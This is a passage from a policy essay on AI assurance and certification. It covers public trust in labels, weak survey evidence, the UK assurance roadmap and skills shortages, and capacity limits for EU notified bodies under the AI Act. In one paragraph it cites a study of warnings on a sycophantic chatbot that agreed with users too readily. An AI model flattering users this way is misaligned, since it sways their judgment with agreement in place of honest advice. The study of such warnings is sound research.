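An employer dealing with the careful certifier should trust labelled tools more and unlabelled ones less, as participants did in the third experiment. The same reaction would lead the employer to the worse tools if the certifier were the lax one, which resembles what Edelman found for TRUSTe's privacy seal. Neither participants in a label experiment nor most buyers can tell the two certifiers apart.

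People may not examine certificates closely. *Public attitudes towards AI assurance*, a study by Thinks Strategy and Insight published on the British government's website, found that for most participants, knowing that a product or service was certified was enough, without further details. They did want the issuer to be independent and expert.

A shortcut like this is risky when the certificate covers only the vendor's management system, because people who read only the word "certified" may think the product itself is certified. Scharowski and de Almeida tested labels attached to a particular service, so their results don't show how often people make this mistake. Researchers could show half the participants in an experiment a certificate for the vendor and the other half a certificate for the tool, then ask everyone whether anyone had tested the tool.

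### What people say and what they do

In most of these studies, people rated a description. They did not pay for the label, give up a cheaper product or suffer harm if the AI was wrong. "Willingness to use" is also an odd measure for hiring, because the employer chooses the CV screener and an applicant can only decide whether to apply.

Opinions can also change without behaviour changing. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested warnings on a chatbot that agreed with its users too readily. Among 2,610 people, the two more specific warnings lowered trust slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but had little effect on how far the chatbot's advice swayed them. These were warnings, not certificates, but a certificate could similarly change what people say about a product without changing how they use it.

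Surveys by companies that sell trust marks need even more caution. TrustedSite, which sells badges to online shops, surveyed 1,295 American consumers in 2026 and reports that 74% are more likely to complete a purchase when they see its badge. Sales data from shops that showed the badge to a random half of their visitors would be much better evidence. The certifier Amtivo designed its survey on trust marks in general more carefully, mixing three invented marks with ten real ones. The number of people who claim to know an invented mark indicates how unreliable such answers are.

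### How many assessors Britain has

The British government uses "AI assurance" for any way of measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is, so the term is broader than conformity assessment. The government published its first study of this market in November 2024. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) lists more than 524 companies, with an estimated 12,500 employees and about £1 billion of gross value added (roughly the value of the companies' output minus the cost of what they buy in). The roadmap also gives 161 as the number of UK-based assurance firms, but doesn't explain how the two counts are related.

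None of these figures shows how many people could competently test a CV screener. Third-party firms make up a relatively small part of the market, and the roadmap calls the quality of what the market sells "unclear". Some organisations issue certificates of competence in AI assurance, but none of them is accredited by UKAS. The government thinks the market could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fall. That would take growth of about 30% a year for 11 years, so the estimate is better read as an ambition than a forecast of capacity.

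Assurance firms, especially small ones, told the government that they struggle to find and keep staff. An assessor may need to know machine learning, law, governance and standards. Research with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, found that auditors also have to judge a system's wider effects on society. Firms mostly train their own auditors, because suitable courses are expensive and few have much practical use.

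### Why the roadmap starts with people

The government considered three ways to raise the quality of assessors: certifying individuals, certifying the procedures they use, and accrediting their firms. It left the certification of AI products out of scope.

The government chose to begin with individuals. A consortium would write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and map what information assessors need from their clients. Professional certification or registration could follow, perhaps for auditors first, since auditing is relatively mature. Even for individuals, the government thought it was too early to set up a regulated professional body.

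Certifying procedures would make services more consistent, but the roadmap gives several reasons to wait. Assessors often combine procedures differently for each client. Best practice is still changing, so a certificate could suggest a consensus that doesn't exist and make it harder to adopt a better method. Certification can also be slow and expensive. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, approval took six months to a year on average, according to a 2021 survey, and many firms stayed out because of the price.

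The government postponed relying on accreditation because assurance services vary too much for one general set of requirements and because few standards exist to accredit firms against. It saw accredited certification of management systems as the most feasible near-term option.

These reasons for waiting are sound, but they also weaken the case for professional certification. An examiner can check whether an auditor understands statistics, the law and the duty to report a conflict of interest, but can't check whether the auditor measures bias correctly until there is an agreed way to measure it.

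techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* describes the consortium as it stood in June 2026. BCS, the professional body for IT, leads the work on professionalisation. The National Physical Laboratory and the AI Security Institute are central to the work on innovation and measurement, and techUK, a trade association for technology companies, leads an industry advisory group. BCS had welcomed the roadmap as reflecting its members' long-standing recommendations, so it is now helping to carry out a policy it asked for. The measurement work could matter more than the new profession, because both accreditation and professional exams need agreed methods.

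The roadmap also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, with a first round planned for spring 2026. UKAS's accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers, which the roadmap described as a pilot, has since gone ahead.

### Notified bodies and the queue

In the EU, a shortage of notified bodies could keep products off the market. Most warnings about this come from Team-NB, the notified bodies' own association. Team-NB (2025) told the Commission that keeping specialists qualified is becoming considerably more expensive, and that poor applications cause extra rounds of review. It questioned how detailed the qualification requirements need to be. Relaxing those requirements would save notified bodies money, but less qualified assessors might miss more defects.

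In 2026 Team-NB estimated that less than two years would remain both to designate notified bodies and to assess medical devices that use AI. It expected bottlenecks, partly because late standards make each assessment more complicated. The trade publication Medtech Insight reports that some member states are behind in appointing the authorities that designate notified bodies. Hiring more specialists can't solve that problem, because a body still has to wait to be designated.

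It is too early for real figures on waiting times or prices under the AI Act, but a hypothetical example shows how delays increase the number of specialists needed. Suppose 200 products each need 45 days of a specialist's time, and each specialist can spend 180 days a year on assessments. If the work is spread over two years, 25 specialists can do it. If designation takes so long that only six months remain, the same work needs 100 specialists. If half of the applications also need another ten days of review, the six-month figure rises to 112.

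Better data would not be hard to collect. The Austrian National Public Health Institute (2026) and its partners ran a survey for the Commission that includes a section on staff, and all 53 notified bodies designated under the EU's medical device and diagnostics rules took part. If the survey also recorded how many specialists can assess machine-learning models and how long AI products wait, lawmakers would not have to rely on a trade association's warnings.
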